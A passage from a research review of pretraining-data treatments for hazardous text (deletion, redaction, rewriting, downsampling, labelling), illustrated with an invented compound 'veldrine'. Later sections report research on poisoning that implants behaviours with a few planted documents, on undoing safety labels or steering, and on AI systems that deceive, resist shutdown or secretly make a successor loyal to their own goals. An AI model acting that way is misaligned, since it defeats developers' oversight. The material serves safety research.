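The commercial service removed people's names whether or not they were private, while the rewriter used context to select which names to remove. As a result, the model trained on the rewritten data learned most of the public facts and none of the private ones. A developer would want a similar result from rewriting a veldrine page.

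The task was easier, however, because each secret was the name of an invented person, which a model could not have learned elsewhere or inferred. A dangerous recipe may appear on other pages, and a model trained on enough chemistry might infer the temperature.

Jiang and colleagues ran a larger test of the rewriter's reliability, planting personal data of 108 types in more than 20,000 sentences. Gemini Pro 1.5 removed 99% of the items, while the commercial service caught only 53%. But about one in five of the numbers that Gemini changed was harmless, such as a scientific measurement with the same digits as an identity number. A rewriter that made this mistake in chemistry documents would introduce errors into correct scientific text.

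### Removing an insult and keeping the facts

When text is toxic, the developer usually wants to keep the information and change how it is worded. Jiang and colleagues tried this on 100,000 pairs of messages from a politics board on 4chan, a forum known for racist and obscene posts. Rewriting lowered the average toxicity score from 0.19 to 0.13, slightly below the score for conversations Gemini wrote from scratch. They also had the rewriter turn facts from the messages into quiz questions. A model fine-tuned on the cleaned messages answered 92% of a 5,000-question sample correctly, more than it did before the fine-tuning.

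Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, developed a more elaborate method called HSPD. It starts with a prompt to rewrite a text without the toxicity. A small model fine-tuned on hate speech then runs alongside the rewriter. Before each new word, the method lowers the rewriter's scores for the words that the toxic model favours most strongly by comparison. It produces 18 versions of each text with different amounts of randomness and keeps the one with the highest value of

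$$\text{score} = \lambda\,(1 - t) + (1 - \lambda)\,s$$

where $t$ is the toxicity of the rewrite, $s$ is its similarity in meaning to the original, and $\lambda$ is a weight that the team set to 0.5.

To test the rewrites, the team fine-tuned existing models on 640 of them, then had each model continue a piece of text 25 times. For GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, the chance that at least one continuation was toxic fell from 54% to 18%. (The paper's abstract gives the starting figure as 0.42, but that is the score of the best rival methods, not of the untreated model.) Rewriting with a prompt alone only reduced the chance to 48%. The full method also made the model's writing much more repetitive. Because the team fine-tuned finished models, the results are only indirect evidence about pretraining.

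The formula would fail on the veldrine page. The page is polite, so its toxicity is close to 0, and its similarity to itself is 1. The original page, including the recipe, would therefore get the highest score. The same would happen in the framework of Jiang and colleagues if the requirement $h$ covered only toxicity. A developer would need a way to score how much a page teaches about making the gas, and would have to stop rewarding similarity in the passages that teach it.

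Keeping the meaning can be a problem even with toxic text, because prejudice can remain after the wording is made milder. In one of the cleaned texts that Shao and colleagues print, a bookseller still describes feeling uneasy when a black man enters the shop.

### Rewriting compared with dropping

Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) directly compared rewriting with deletion in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*. They used BabyLMs, small models trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child hears and reads by the age of 13. Training one takes about 30 GPU-hours, compared with more than 500 for a standard model of the same general design, which made it practical to train a new model for each treatment.

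About 3.4% of the sentences in the researchers' corpus were toxic or hateful. In one version, Llama 3.3 70B rewrote these sentences while preserving their meaning, and the researchers discarded the few it could not clean up. In another, they dropped all of these sentences. They then measured bias by checking how often each trained model preferred a stereotyped sentence to one that contradicted the stereotype.

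Rewriting the toxic sentences slightly improved the model's general performance but barely reduced its bias. Dropping them clearly reduced bias but made performance slightly worse. When the same number of harmless sentences were dropped instead, performance fell by a similar amount, but bias did not fall as much. This suggests that dropping the toxic sentences reduced bias because they were toxic, and not merely because the model trained on less text.

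Trhlik and colleagues suggest that rewriting had so little effect because it brought Llama's own style and biases into the corpus. The instruction to preserve meaning may be another reason, since an insult that relies on a stereotype still conveys the stereotype after a model has made it polite.

The models were tiny, and a test of stereotypes is very different from a test of weapons knowledge. Still, the result shows that rewriting can make a corpus look much cleaner while barely changing what a model learns from it.

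### Two instructions for the same page

The rewriter's instructions largely determine what stays in the document. Suppose a ruder version of the veldrine page contains the sentence "Any idiot can clear a room: heat veldrine with salt to 80 degrees and let the gas do the rest." A developer could ask for two quite different rewrites.

| Instruction | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Keep the facts, change the tone | Veldrine gives off a poisonous gas when heated with salt to 80 degrees, which can make a room unsafe. |
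| Keep the subject, remove the method | Veldrine can give off a poisonous gas, which makes it dangerous in enclosed spaces. |

A toxicity classifier would flag neither sentence, but only the second protects against someone who wants to make the gas. The first is arguably more dangerous than the original because it is clearer and looks more like text from a reliable source.

Most of the prompts Maini and colleagues used are closer to the first instruction. One of their early prompts asked for a summary that avoided explicit details, but they found the results overly sanitised and missing important information, so they revised the prompts to preserve more. The version they found most successful includes the instruction "Don't eliminate any of the ideas, just rephrase them", though it also tells the model to use its discretion to filter out harmful content.

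For a page about the Holocaust or a lynching, this makes sense, because a reader needs the facts to understand the harm. For a weapons recipe, the two parts of the prompt conflict, and the result depends on which part the 8-billion-parameter model follows. Some rewrites would probably keep the recipe's temperature and others would omit it.

The second instruction is hard to follow because the rewriter has to know which details make up the method. The temperature is obviously one of them, but so is the salt, and perhaps the fact that the reaction needs heat at all. A rewriter that knows little chemistry may remove the numbers and keep the one detail an attacker lacked. A reader of even the mildest version still learns that veldrine is worth investigating.

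### Refusals, inventions and cost

Many language models refuse to work with harmful text, even to make it harmless. In *LLM in the Loop*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite 11,905 hateful social media posts for a dataset called ParaDeHate. They chose it partly because it refused less often than the larger GPT-4o. It still failed on 4,103 posts at first, and a more detailed prompt produced rewrites for only 474 of them. That left 8,276 rewrites, a loss of 30% of the posts.

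A developer that detects when the model refuses to rewrite a document can drop that document. Undetected refusals could put thousands of apologies into the corpus in place of the original pages. Losing the original does no harm if it was a weapons recipe, but it defeats much of the purpose of rewriting if it was a harmless virology lecture.

Rewriters also invent details. In Maini and colleagues' lynching postcard example, the child describes people hanging from trees, although the original page mentions no trees. An invented detail could make a weapons recipe useless, but a rewriter that is good at chemistry could also correct a mistake or supply a missing step. This is a particular danger with methods like REWIRE, which encourage the rewriter to fill gaps in the original.

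The rewriter's style can also be a problem. The prompts that Maini and colleagues print produce text for middle-school pupils. A virology lecture turned into a script for a children's video no longer teaches virology at the level a researcher needs. Rewriting every flagged page this way would keep the subjects of the 99,900 harmless pages in the example but lose much of their science.

Yuan and colleagues also compared rewriters trained on examples written by GPT-4o-mini with rewriters trained on examples written by people. Those trained on GPT-4o-mini's examples wrote more fluently (91% of sentences were judged fluent, against 71%) but preserved meaning less well (scoring 0.70 against 0.85). A rewriter may also have the faults it is supposed to remove. In a stress test in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (Zhang, Jiang and Zou, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave toxic responses to 39.5% of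 the prompts.

The computing that rewriting requires is a weaker objection for hazardous text than for low-quality text. Jiang and colleagues estimate that rewriting a dataset takes, at worst, about a third as much computing as training a model on it. In the example, only 1.1% of the documents need rewriting, so this would take about 0.4% as much computing as the training run. Writing 18 versions of each, as Shao and colleagues do, would raise that to about 7%. A smaller rewriter could lower it. After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, Google's Flash 8B removed personal data better than the much larger Gemini Pro 1.5.

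### Testing what the model still knows

A developer could find out whether "keep the subject, remove the method" works on weapons-related text only by training a model on the rewrites and testing its knowledge. The experiments by Maini, Jiang, Shao and Trhlik and their colleagues instead measured compliance, toxicity or bias, or, for the invented companies, knowledge of harmless facts.

O'Brien and colleagues tested false rewrites of biology documents, which showed no clear advantage over deletion. But they intended those rewrites to mislead the model. A developer who wants to preserve the science would ask for rewrites that keep the true information and leave out the dangerous method. The team suspects that even false documents can make a model better at guessing. If so, true ones on the same subject might help it guess even better.

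A direct test would compare a model trained on the rewritten documents with one trained on a corpus without the flagged documents. If rewriting worked, the first model would do no better than the second on questions about the dangerous topics, would be just as hard to retrain on those topics, and would do better on questions about the surrounding science. The developer should replace the deleted documents with safe text on the same subjects, as O'Brien and colleagues did in mid-training. Otherwise, rewriting could look better only because the first model was trained on more biology text.

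## How little hazardous text is enough to teach a model

Suppose the veldrine recipe appears on 20 pages of a corpus and a classifier catches 95% of hazardous pages. Deleting the flagged pages would leave one of the 20 on average, and keeping a random tenth of them would leave about three. If a model needs hundreds of pages to learn a recipe, that difference hardly matters, and the developer can choose whichever treatment preserves more of the harmless chemistry. If one page is enough, even deletion may fail because the classifier misses a page on average.

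Researchers have mostly studied how much text a model needs by using harmless facts, such as a person's birthplace, because they can either count the documents that state a fact or invent the fact themselves.

### Facts that few documents mention

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

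These counts overstate how often a model saw the answer. The team read one document for each of 300 questions, and 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. So out of ten counted documents, probably three or four state the fact.

Rare facts might also be harder, so the team trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the counted documents for a sample of questions. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many documents, but about equally poorly on questions that had few. BLOOM's 25% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ten documents can teach a fact, since a model may get some of those answers by guessing or from related text.

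Recent models also know more about things that people mention more often. *KoAGE* (2026) tested language models on newly coined Korean words. Across five models from 2025 and 2026, accuracy rose by 5.5 percentage points for each unit increase in the logarithm of a word's mentions in a corpus, after allowing for the word's age. The corpus was only a stand-in for the models' training data.

Researchers can count exactly how many times a model sees a fact if they invent the fact themselves. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes models with 360 million parameters whose training text included fictional facts. The models' scores on multiple-choice questions rose quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

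Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on made-up biographies and used the models' accuracy to calculate how many bits of information they had stored. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more than the paper's estimate of the information in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. A weapons recipe would take up a tiny part of that, so a developer can't rely on limited capacity to keep a model from learning one.

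Those models were trained only on biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of junk for every useful token, the models stored 20 times less of the useful knowledge at 100 exposures to each fact, but only 3 times less at 300 and 1.3 times less at 1,000. Other text interferes most with learning rare facts, which is reassuring if hazardous pages are rare.

However, putting a special token in front of the useful text removed most of this effect, reducing the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The token that Lee and colleagues put before each hazardous sentence could therefore help the model learn the sentence better than it would from an unmarked page.

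### Forgetting between exposures

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how models learn and forget individual facts. They continued training partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and added a few passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, 100 training steps apart. Each time a passage appeared, the model got better at predicting its key phrases, then lost some of that gain as it trained on other text.

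Let $R$ be the share of the gain that remains $t$ steps after its peak. The team found that $R$ fell in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of $t$:

$$\Delta R \approx -a \log\left(\frac{t_2}{t_1}\right)$$

The model therefore forgets about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000, and a larger $a$ means faster forgetting. Gains add up if the fact reappears in the training data before the previous gain has disappeared. If the gaps are always longer than that, the model starts from nothing each time and never learns the fact, however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues call the longest gap that still allows learning the *learnability threshold*.

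This is a good argument for downsampling. Keeping one page in ten makes the average gap between appearances of a recipe ten times longer, which could push it past the threshold. But the threshold is a hypothesis that the team derived by extrapolating their forgetting curves, and they expect it to vary with the kind of fact and the number of related facts in the corpus. A model might remember a recipe across longer gaps than an invented fact about a government of Mars if the corpus also covers the related chemistry. The larger model also gained more from each exposure than the smaller one.

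In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested dilution by training models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on either 100 or 500 billion tokens, with book passages, biographies and test questions inserted up to 256 times each. Models memorised a text less well when the same number of copies appeared in the larger corpus. They could also forget texts that appeared only early in training. Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive text and placing it early.

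A developer could train on flagged pages first without losing any harmless science. But in Rathi and Radford's medical experiment, loss masking was much less effective when it started late. Their models had already trained on a great deal of medical text by then, whereas Wei and colleagues' inserted texts made up less than 0.1% of the training tokens. Early placement may therefore work for a few scattered recipes but fail for a whole subject.

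### A threshold in the data mixture

The strongest evidence for downsampling is in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), in which Gu, Lyu and colleagues trained models on made-up biographies mixed with web pages and varied the share of biographies. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing about 320,000 people when their biographies made up 25% of the text or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, rose from near-zero accuracy at a 30% share to 80% at a 40% share.

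At a 20% share, extending the smaller model's training until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times barely improved its accuracy, which stayed near zero.

Hazardous pages will never make up 20% of a corpus, but so many people shared the biographies' 20% that the facts about any one person were rare. Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by treating the model as having limited storage, which training fills with whatever reduces its errors most. Storing one more bit about a fact reduces the average error in proportion to $f$, the frequency with which the fact appears. Using the same storage for general web text also reduces the error, but by less and less as the model grows. A fact is therefore worth storing only if its frequency exceeds

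$$f_{\text{thres}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

where $M$ is the size of the model and $\alpha$ describes how quickly the error on web text falls with size. When the team gave different biographies different frequencies, they measured an exponent of 1.152, close to the 1.283 that their theory predicted. At the measured value, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. Larger models in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families likewise knew about less popular subjects on Wikipedia.

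The threshold also applied to a simple skill, as models learned to calculate the slope of a line only when worked examples made up enough of the text. Real documents vary more than these examples or the biographies, and Gu and colleagues expect less abrupt jumps in learning for a varied dataset as a whole.

A developer could try to keep the text on each recipe below the amount a model needs to learn it, but larger models need less. Tests on small models could also be misleading, because a small model might learn nothing from the flagged pages that remain after downsampling, while a large one trained on the same corpus learns the recipe.

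Gu and colleagues used downsampling to make models learn more. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from the biographies in its training data when all 1.28 million were included. When the team randomly dropped half of them but kept the total share of biographies fixed, each remaining one appeared more often and accuracy rose to 37%. A developer who downsamples flagged chemistry pages and then repeats the remaining ones to restore the amount of chemistry would likewise make any surviving recipe appear more often, and so make it easier to learn. Filling the gap with unflagged text would avoid this.

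### A fixed number of planted documents

Shilov and colleagues cite a contrary finding by Souly and colleagues (2025) that a small, nearly constant number of malicious documents can implant a behaviour in a model, even as models and datasets grow. If the effect depends on the number of documents rather than their share of the corpus, a developer can't rely on trillions of harmless tokens to dilute the hazard, and downsampling would have to leave almost no hazardous documents.

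The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. The threshold that Gu and colleagues measured is a share of the training text. Suppose a developer makes a model ten times larger and trains it on ten times as much text. The share needed to learn a fact falls by a factor of 14, but the corpus is ten times longer, so the number of appearances needed falls by only about 30%. This is a rough calculation from small models, but it gives a nearly constant number of appearances. Dilution would then protect a model of a given size, but developers would lose that protection as they scaled up the model along with the corpus.

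Planting a behaviour probably takes less text than teaching a dangerous skill. An attacker can write every document to teach the same simple link, such as an odd response to an odd phrase, and little else in the corpus will contain the phrase or contradict the link. Making a weapon usually takes many steps, and the model has to piece them together from pages that describe them differently and sometimes wrongly.

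But a capable model may already know most of the steps from ordinary chemistry. If it lacks only the temperature at which veldrine gives off gas, it has to learn a single number, which is much more like learning a planted link than learning a skill. The finding about planted documents is therefore most worrying for short recipes that depend on common knowledge.

### When the classifier makes more mistakes

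Rathi and Radford tested how much hazard filtering suffers when the labels are wrong. Their best classifier agreed with their reference labels on a share $a = 0.89$ of medical and non-medical tokens. They then flipped each of its labels with probability $r$. A flipped label is wrong if it was right before, and an unflipped one is wrong if it was wrong before, so the new error rate is

$$e = 1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a)$$

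Flipping 5% of the labels raises their error rate from 11% to about 15%. In tests on models with up to 521 million parameters, trained at each level of noise, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and then the damage levelled off as the labels got worse. Shilov and colleagues saw a similar drop when they tried to keep a model from learning Spanish and the filter missed even a little of the Spanish text.

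One explanation is that the first text to slip through teaches a model the most. However, medicine and Spanish are both common in these corpora. By the usual rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with 521 million parameters would train on about 10 billion tokens, so missing 5% of the medical text would let in tens of millions of tokens, as much as several hundred books. A few missed pages about a rare weapon could still fall below Gu and colleagues' threshold. Besides letting medical text in, the random flips removed harmless text.

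Real classifiers make mistakes that are less random. A classifier that misses one page on the veldrine recipe because of its unusual notation may miss all 20. An average recall of 95% therefore doesn't mean that the filter catches 95% of the pages on each recipe.

Rathi and Radford found that a developer can compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold and removing more text. Larger models could still learn a lot about other subjects from the remaining text, but stricter filtering made the models worse on all subjects.

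Gu and colleagues' exponent somewhat supports Rathi and Radford's suspicion that much larger models may learn from the few samples that a filter misses. If the trend continued from the models in *Deep Ignorance* up to Kimi K3, which is about 400 times larger, K3 could learn facts that made up a share of its training text about 1,000 times smaller than those models need. Nobody has tested the trend at that size.

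Rathi and Radford think filtering would remain useful even then. A model that had seen only a few samples would have to reason at length about the forbidden subject, which would give monitoring software more chances to detect misuse. This helps only if the developer runs the model on its own servers.

### Why several rewrites can teach more than one page

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found, in an earlier part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models*, that a model may memorise a text without being able to use the facts in it. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, with six facts about each, such as birth date, university and employer. After training a model on the biographies, they taught it to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half.

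A model trained on one biography per person could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%. Repeating the single biographies instead did not work, even for a model with 682 million parameters trained on them 1,350 times.

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the cause in the models' internal activity. When the models were trained on one biography per person, they could almost never read the employer from a model's activity just after the person's name. The model had linked the employer to the preceding sentences, such as the one about the university, so a question that gave only the name did not elicit it. When the models were trained on five varied biographies per person, Allen-Zhu and Li could read the employer from the name alone nearly every time.

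A model that has seen one veldrine page twelve times might therefore be able to complete the page's text but not tell someone how to make the gas. Twelve rewrites of that page, in different styles but all keeping the salt and the 80 degrees, could teach it to explain how. NVIDIA's pipeline rewrites its best pages in five ways, which is useful for teaching ordinary facts but would be dangerous for this recipe.

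A recipe is not safe just because it appears in only one wording. When Allen-Zhu and Li included several biographies for only some people, the model also became much better at answering questions about people with one. Rewriting ordinary chemistry pages could similarly make a recipe with one wording easier to retrieve. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions and answers about half of the people into the original training, the model answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. Developers who add question-and-answer pairs to their corpora, as NVIDIA does, may already be training models to retrieve such facts.

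The benefit of new wording may also be smaller in a normal training run. When Chang and colleagues inserted their invented passages ten times, exact copies produced larger gains at first than paraphrases. The model forgot the copies faster, and by the end of the experiment the gains were about equal. So twelve rewrites may teach little more than twelve copies, but either set would probably teach more than the one page the developer started with.

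Shortening a text around its facts can have an even larger effect. Gu and colleagues added short entries to a set of Wikipedia biographies, giving only a name, a birth date and an occupation. Together, the entries were 30% as long as the original biographies, and the share of biographical text in the training data stayed the same. The model learned 20 times as many facts. They compare this with the question-and-answer pairs and lists of facts in Nemotron-CC. Rewriting a flagged page in these formats could make a recipe much easier to learn.

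### The treatments ranked by residue

The table ranks the treatments by how much hazardous text they are likely to leave in the training data, from least to most. It uses an example in which the classifier misses 500 of 10,000 hazardous pages, and assumes the developer treats only flagged pages.

| Treatment | Hazardous text that remains | Evidence about what models learn |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the page | 500 missed pages | Measured on weapons-related biology |
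| Redact the passage | 500 missed pages, and clues around the gaps | Measured on medicine |
| Mask the loss | The same, with the passages still there as context | Measured on medicine |
| Rewrite without the method | 500 missed pages, and 95 to 950 failed rewrites | Inferred |
| Keep one page in ten | 500 missed pages, and about 950 others | Inferred |
| Give the page a tenth of the weight | All 10,000 pages, most at low weight | Inferred |
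| Keep the page with a label | All 10,000 pages at full weight | Measured: models learn the material |
| Rephrase and keep the facts | All 10,000 pages, perhaps easier to learn from | Inferred from invented biographies |

Whether redaction or dropping works better depends on where the developer looks for hazardous passages. Redaction did better in the medical experiment, where the token classifier searched every page. Dropping probably leaves less hazardous information when a recipe appears on a few pages full of clues to it. A developer could drop those pages and redact stray passages elsewhere. Masking ranks below redaction because it held up less well against fine-tuning.

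Whether rewriting ranks above downsampling depends on how often the rewriter fails. The range in the table assumes that it fails on 1% to 10% of the hazardous pages, but nobody has measured the failure rate on weapons-related text. Loss weighting ranks below downsampling because it leaves every recipe in the corpus.

Gradient routing doesn't fit in the table because it acts on the model's parameters rather than the text. It is the only approach here with measured evidence that it reduces what a model learns from pages the classifier misses.

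How much the ranking matters depends on how common a recipe is. If it appears on a single page, that page has a 5% chance of staying in the corpus if the developer deletes all flagged pages, and a 14.5% chance if the developer keeps one in ten. If it appears on 2,000 pages, deletion leaves about 100 and downsampling about 290. In the experiment with fictional facts, the models' scores were still rising steeply between 100 and 290.

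## Whether a model must see harmful material to handle it well

Ranking treatments by how much hazardous text they leave in the training data makes sense only if training on less of that text makes a model safer. Several researchers who work on toxic text doubt this. They argue that a model trained on little racist abuse is poor at recognising it, and so is harder to train out of producing it. Maini and colleagues' results also give reason for doubt, since their models trained on only the safest pages complied with more harmful requests than those trained on raw web text.

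If the argument also holds for weapons, deleting every page about veldrine would produce a model that hasn't learned the recipe but also hasn't learned to be careful when someone asks for it. The developer might then prefer a treatment that keeps some of the hazardous text, such as labelling it.

### What a toxicity filter costs

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured what a model loses when a developer filters out toxic text. They scored each document in C4 from 0 to 1 with Perspective, a tool from Jigsaw that estimates how likely a text is to be insulting, obscene or threatening. They removed documents above a chosen score and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the rest. Then they measured how often the model produced toxic text and, after fine-tuning it on labelled examples, how well it identified toxic text written by others.

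| Documents kept | Share of C4 | Change in toxic output | Change in toxicity detection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Score up to 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Score up to 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Score up to 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Score up to 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| All | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Score above 0.06 | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output and made detection about 5% worse. Nearly all of that loss came from two sets of hate speech designed to mislead classifiers. On the harder of the two, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while on a third test it fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. Exposure to toxic text seems to matter most for recognising less obvious toxicity.

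The last row of the table suggests that the toxic text itself matters, and not only the amount of training text. The strictest filter removed 39% of the text, which could have made the model worse at many things. For the last row, the team instead removed the *least* toxic documents, and detection improved although the model had less to train on. They recommend this inverse filter to anyone building a model to identify toxic text. All the models saw labelled toxic examples during fine-tuning, but this brief training did not fully make up for what the toxicity filter had removed.

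### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text to the training data. Their reasoning starts from how a model represents ideas. Researchers can often find a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a feature such as toxicity. A model has more features than dimensions to put them in, so the directions overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, the team defines its entanglement as its greatest overlap with any other feature:

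$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

An entanglement value of 0 means that the feature has its own direction. At a value near 1, suppressing toxicity also suppresses something unrelated. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as the team trained the model on more examples of it. They therefore expected toxicity to be easier to suppress in a model trained on more toxic text.

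They tested this on OLMo models with 1 billion parameters. They trained every model on the same roughly 20 billion tokens of C4, and added 4chan posts to make up as much as 25% of the text. They then applied steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction as it writes. The table gives toxicity scores on a scale of 0 to 100 for two sets of prompts, and the loss on ordinary web text as a measure of the damage.

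| Training text | Steering | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| With 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| With 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| With 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the C4 model. With weak steering, it became much less toxic than the C4 model, at almost the same loss. The advantage was less consistent under heavier steering. At a loss of about 2.85, the 4chan model did far better on the ToxiGen prompts but no better on RealToxicityPrompts.

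Toxic training text also helped when the team changed the models' weights instead of steering them. After preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers, the ToxiGen score was 27.5 with 10% 4chan text and 38.9 without it. The gain from ordinary fine-tuning was less than two points. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the text, the steered models became more toxic again, though they stayed less toxic than the C4 model.

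Both studies used small models, and Longpre and colleagues published theirs in 2023. Kimi K3 has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters as their models. A model that large has room for many more separate features, so it might learn to represent toxicity clearly even if toxic text made up a much smaller share of its training data. Ordinary web text already contains some toxic pages, so the results are a better argument against strict toxicity filters than for adding abusive text from 4chan.

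Steering is also easy to undo, because anyone who downloads the 4chan model can run it without steering. It is then more toxic than the model trained on C4.

### Refusing questions about an unfamiliar subject

Removing a whole subject seems to have a different effect from removing a tone. Rathi and Radford tested whether models that had learned very little medicine could still learn to refuse medical questions. They fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse common health questions in one sentence and to answer general requests normally. They gave the models new questions of both kinds and had Claude Sonnet 4 identify the refusals. They repeated the training with three random seeds.

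The model trained with redaction refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse notably more general requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering did worst. It refused harmless general requests almost as often as health questions, so it had not learned which questions to refuse.

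Rathi and Radford think this is compatible with the findings on toxicity because the two tasks differ in difficulty. Abuse consists largely of words that also appear often in harmless training text, so the model has to distinguish abusive uses from harmless ones. A question about catheters contains words that the redacted model has hardly ever trained on, so the model only has to detect that the subject is unfamiliar to refuse the question.

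They checked this by fitting simple classifiers to the models' internal activity. The classifiers separated medical from non-medical words almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as models grew. But in the filtered models they did poorly at separating words in neurology papers from words in infectious disease papers, as one would expect if all of medicine were equally unfamiliar to those models. A developer could not easily teach such a model to refuse questions about one disease and answer questions about another.

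This may also explain why document filtering failed. Dropping medical pages leaves many medical words in other pages, so medicine remains partly familiar to the model and the boundary is harder to find.

The result may not apply to weapons. Medicine has a large vocabulary of its own, while a weapons recipe may use the same words as any other chemistry. If a developer removes only the veldrine recipe, a question about heating a compound with salt will still look familiar to the model. The experiment also compared health questions only with general requests. Comparing them with biology questions would have been a harder test, as would trying to trick the model into answering.

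### Keeping the text with a label

A developer who accepts that a model should see harmful text can still try to stop the model from imitating it. Conditional training, the labelling method that worked best overall for Korbak and colleagues, puts a "good" or "bad" token before each sentence in the training data. The developer then starts each output with the good token when the model is used. Models trained this way did about as well as ordinary ones on most tests of language ability.

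Labels worked better when the model saw them from the start. A model with labels throughout its training produced 1.3 pieces of personal data per 1,000 characters, compared with 1.8 for a model that had labels only in the second half. It also resisted attack for longer when the team had another language model write prompts to provoke personal data and improve them over ten rounds. The model with labels throughout took all ten rounds to leak as much as the model with late labels did after one. But the attacks were still becoming more effective in the tenth round, and the models were tiny, even for 2023.

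Google used a similar method in a much larger system, its 2023 language model PaLM 2. Korbak and colleagues mention that its developers got good results on toxicity by adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data. Li and colleagues had less success with labels written in ordinary words. They told a model in training whether each post was toxic, then prompted it for a non-toxic post. This cut the score on the ToxiGen prompts to 19.0, less than half that of the plain C4 model, but hardly helped on RealToxicityPrompts, where the score was 30.1 against 31.2.

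Maini and colleagues labelled harmful text by inserting a warning token at random positions in every flagged passage, enough to fill 5% of its length. They never used the token in safe text. Rates of 3% and 10% worked less well. The model learns to predict the token when the surrounding text is harmful, and the team used these predictions to guide what the model writes. At each step, their search method checks how likely the warning token is to follow each of several possible continuations. It discards the half where the token is most likely, then keeps the most fluent of the rest.

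After the fine-tuning on school mathematics, which weakens refusals, the model pretrained with warning tokens complied with about 8% of harmful requests. A model given the tokens only in instruction training complied with about 30%. The tokens may not explain the whole gap. The team describes the second model's pretraining as standard, which suggests it also lacked the rewrites and moral lessons.

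Labels change what a model tends to write but leave the harmful information in the model. That is acceptable for insults, since almost anyone can write one without help. For the veldrine recipe, these methods have the same weakness as Lee and colleagues' method. Someone who has downloaded the model can start with the bad token, or skip the search that avoids the warning token.

### Stories about badly behaved AI

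Training data also includes a great deal of text about AI, much of it about machines that deceive people or resist being switched off. Some researchers worry that a model told to act as an AI assistant will behave like the AI systems described there. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared removing such text with adding text about AI systems that behave well.

Their baseline was the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*, and they trained the other models at the same size. To remove documents, they used a list of terms to flag about 9% of the web text, then replaced the flagged documents with repeats of others. To add documents, they had language models write millions of them, such as news reports, textbook chapters and science fiction, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and chooses correctly. They trained another model on documents in which the AI chooses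 wrongly. In each case the new documents made up about 1% of the training text.

Each question in the test gives a model a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can either follow its developers' goals or secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own goals. The team wrote documents to match 2,671 of the questions and held back another 1,503, which were based on textbooks, to see whether the effect would carry over to them.

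| Training text | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, questions held back |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped, but adding good examples helped far more. Doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. Tice and colleagues note that in many of their documents the AI considers the harmful action, explains what is wrong with it and rejects it. The training data without text about AI contained almost no examples of such a choice.

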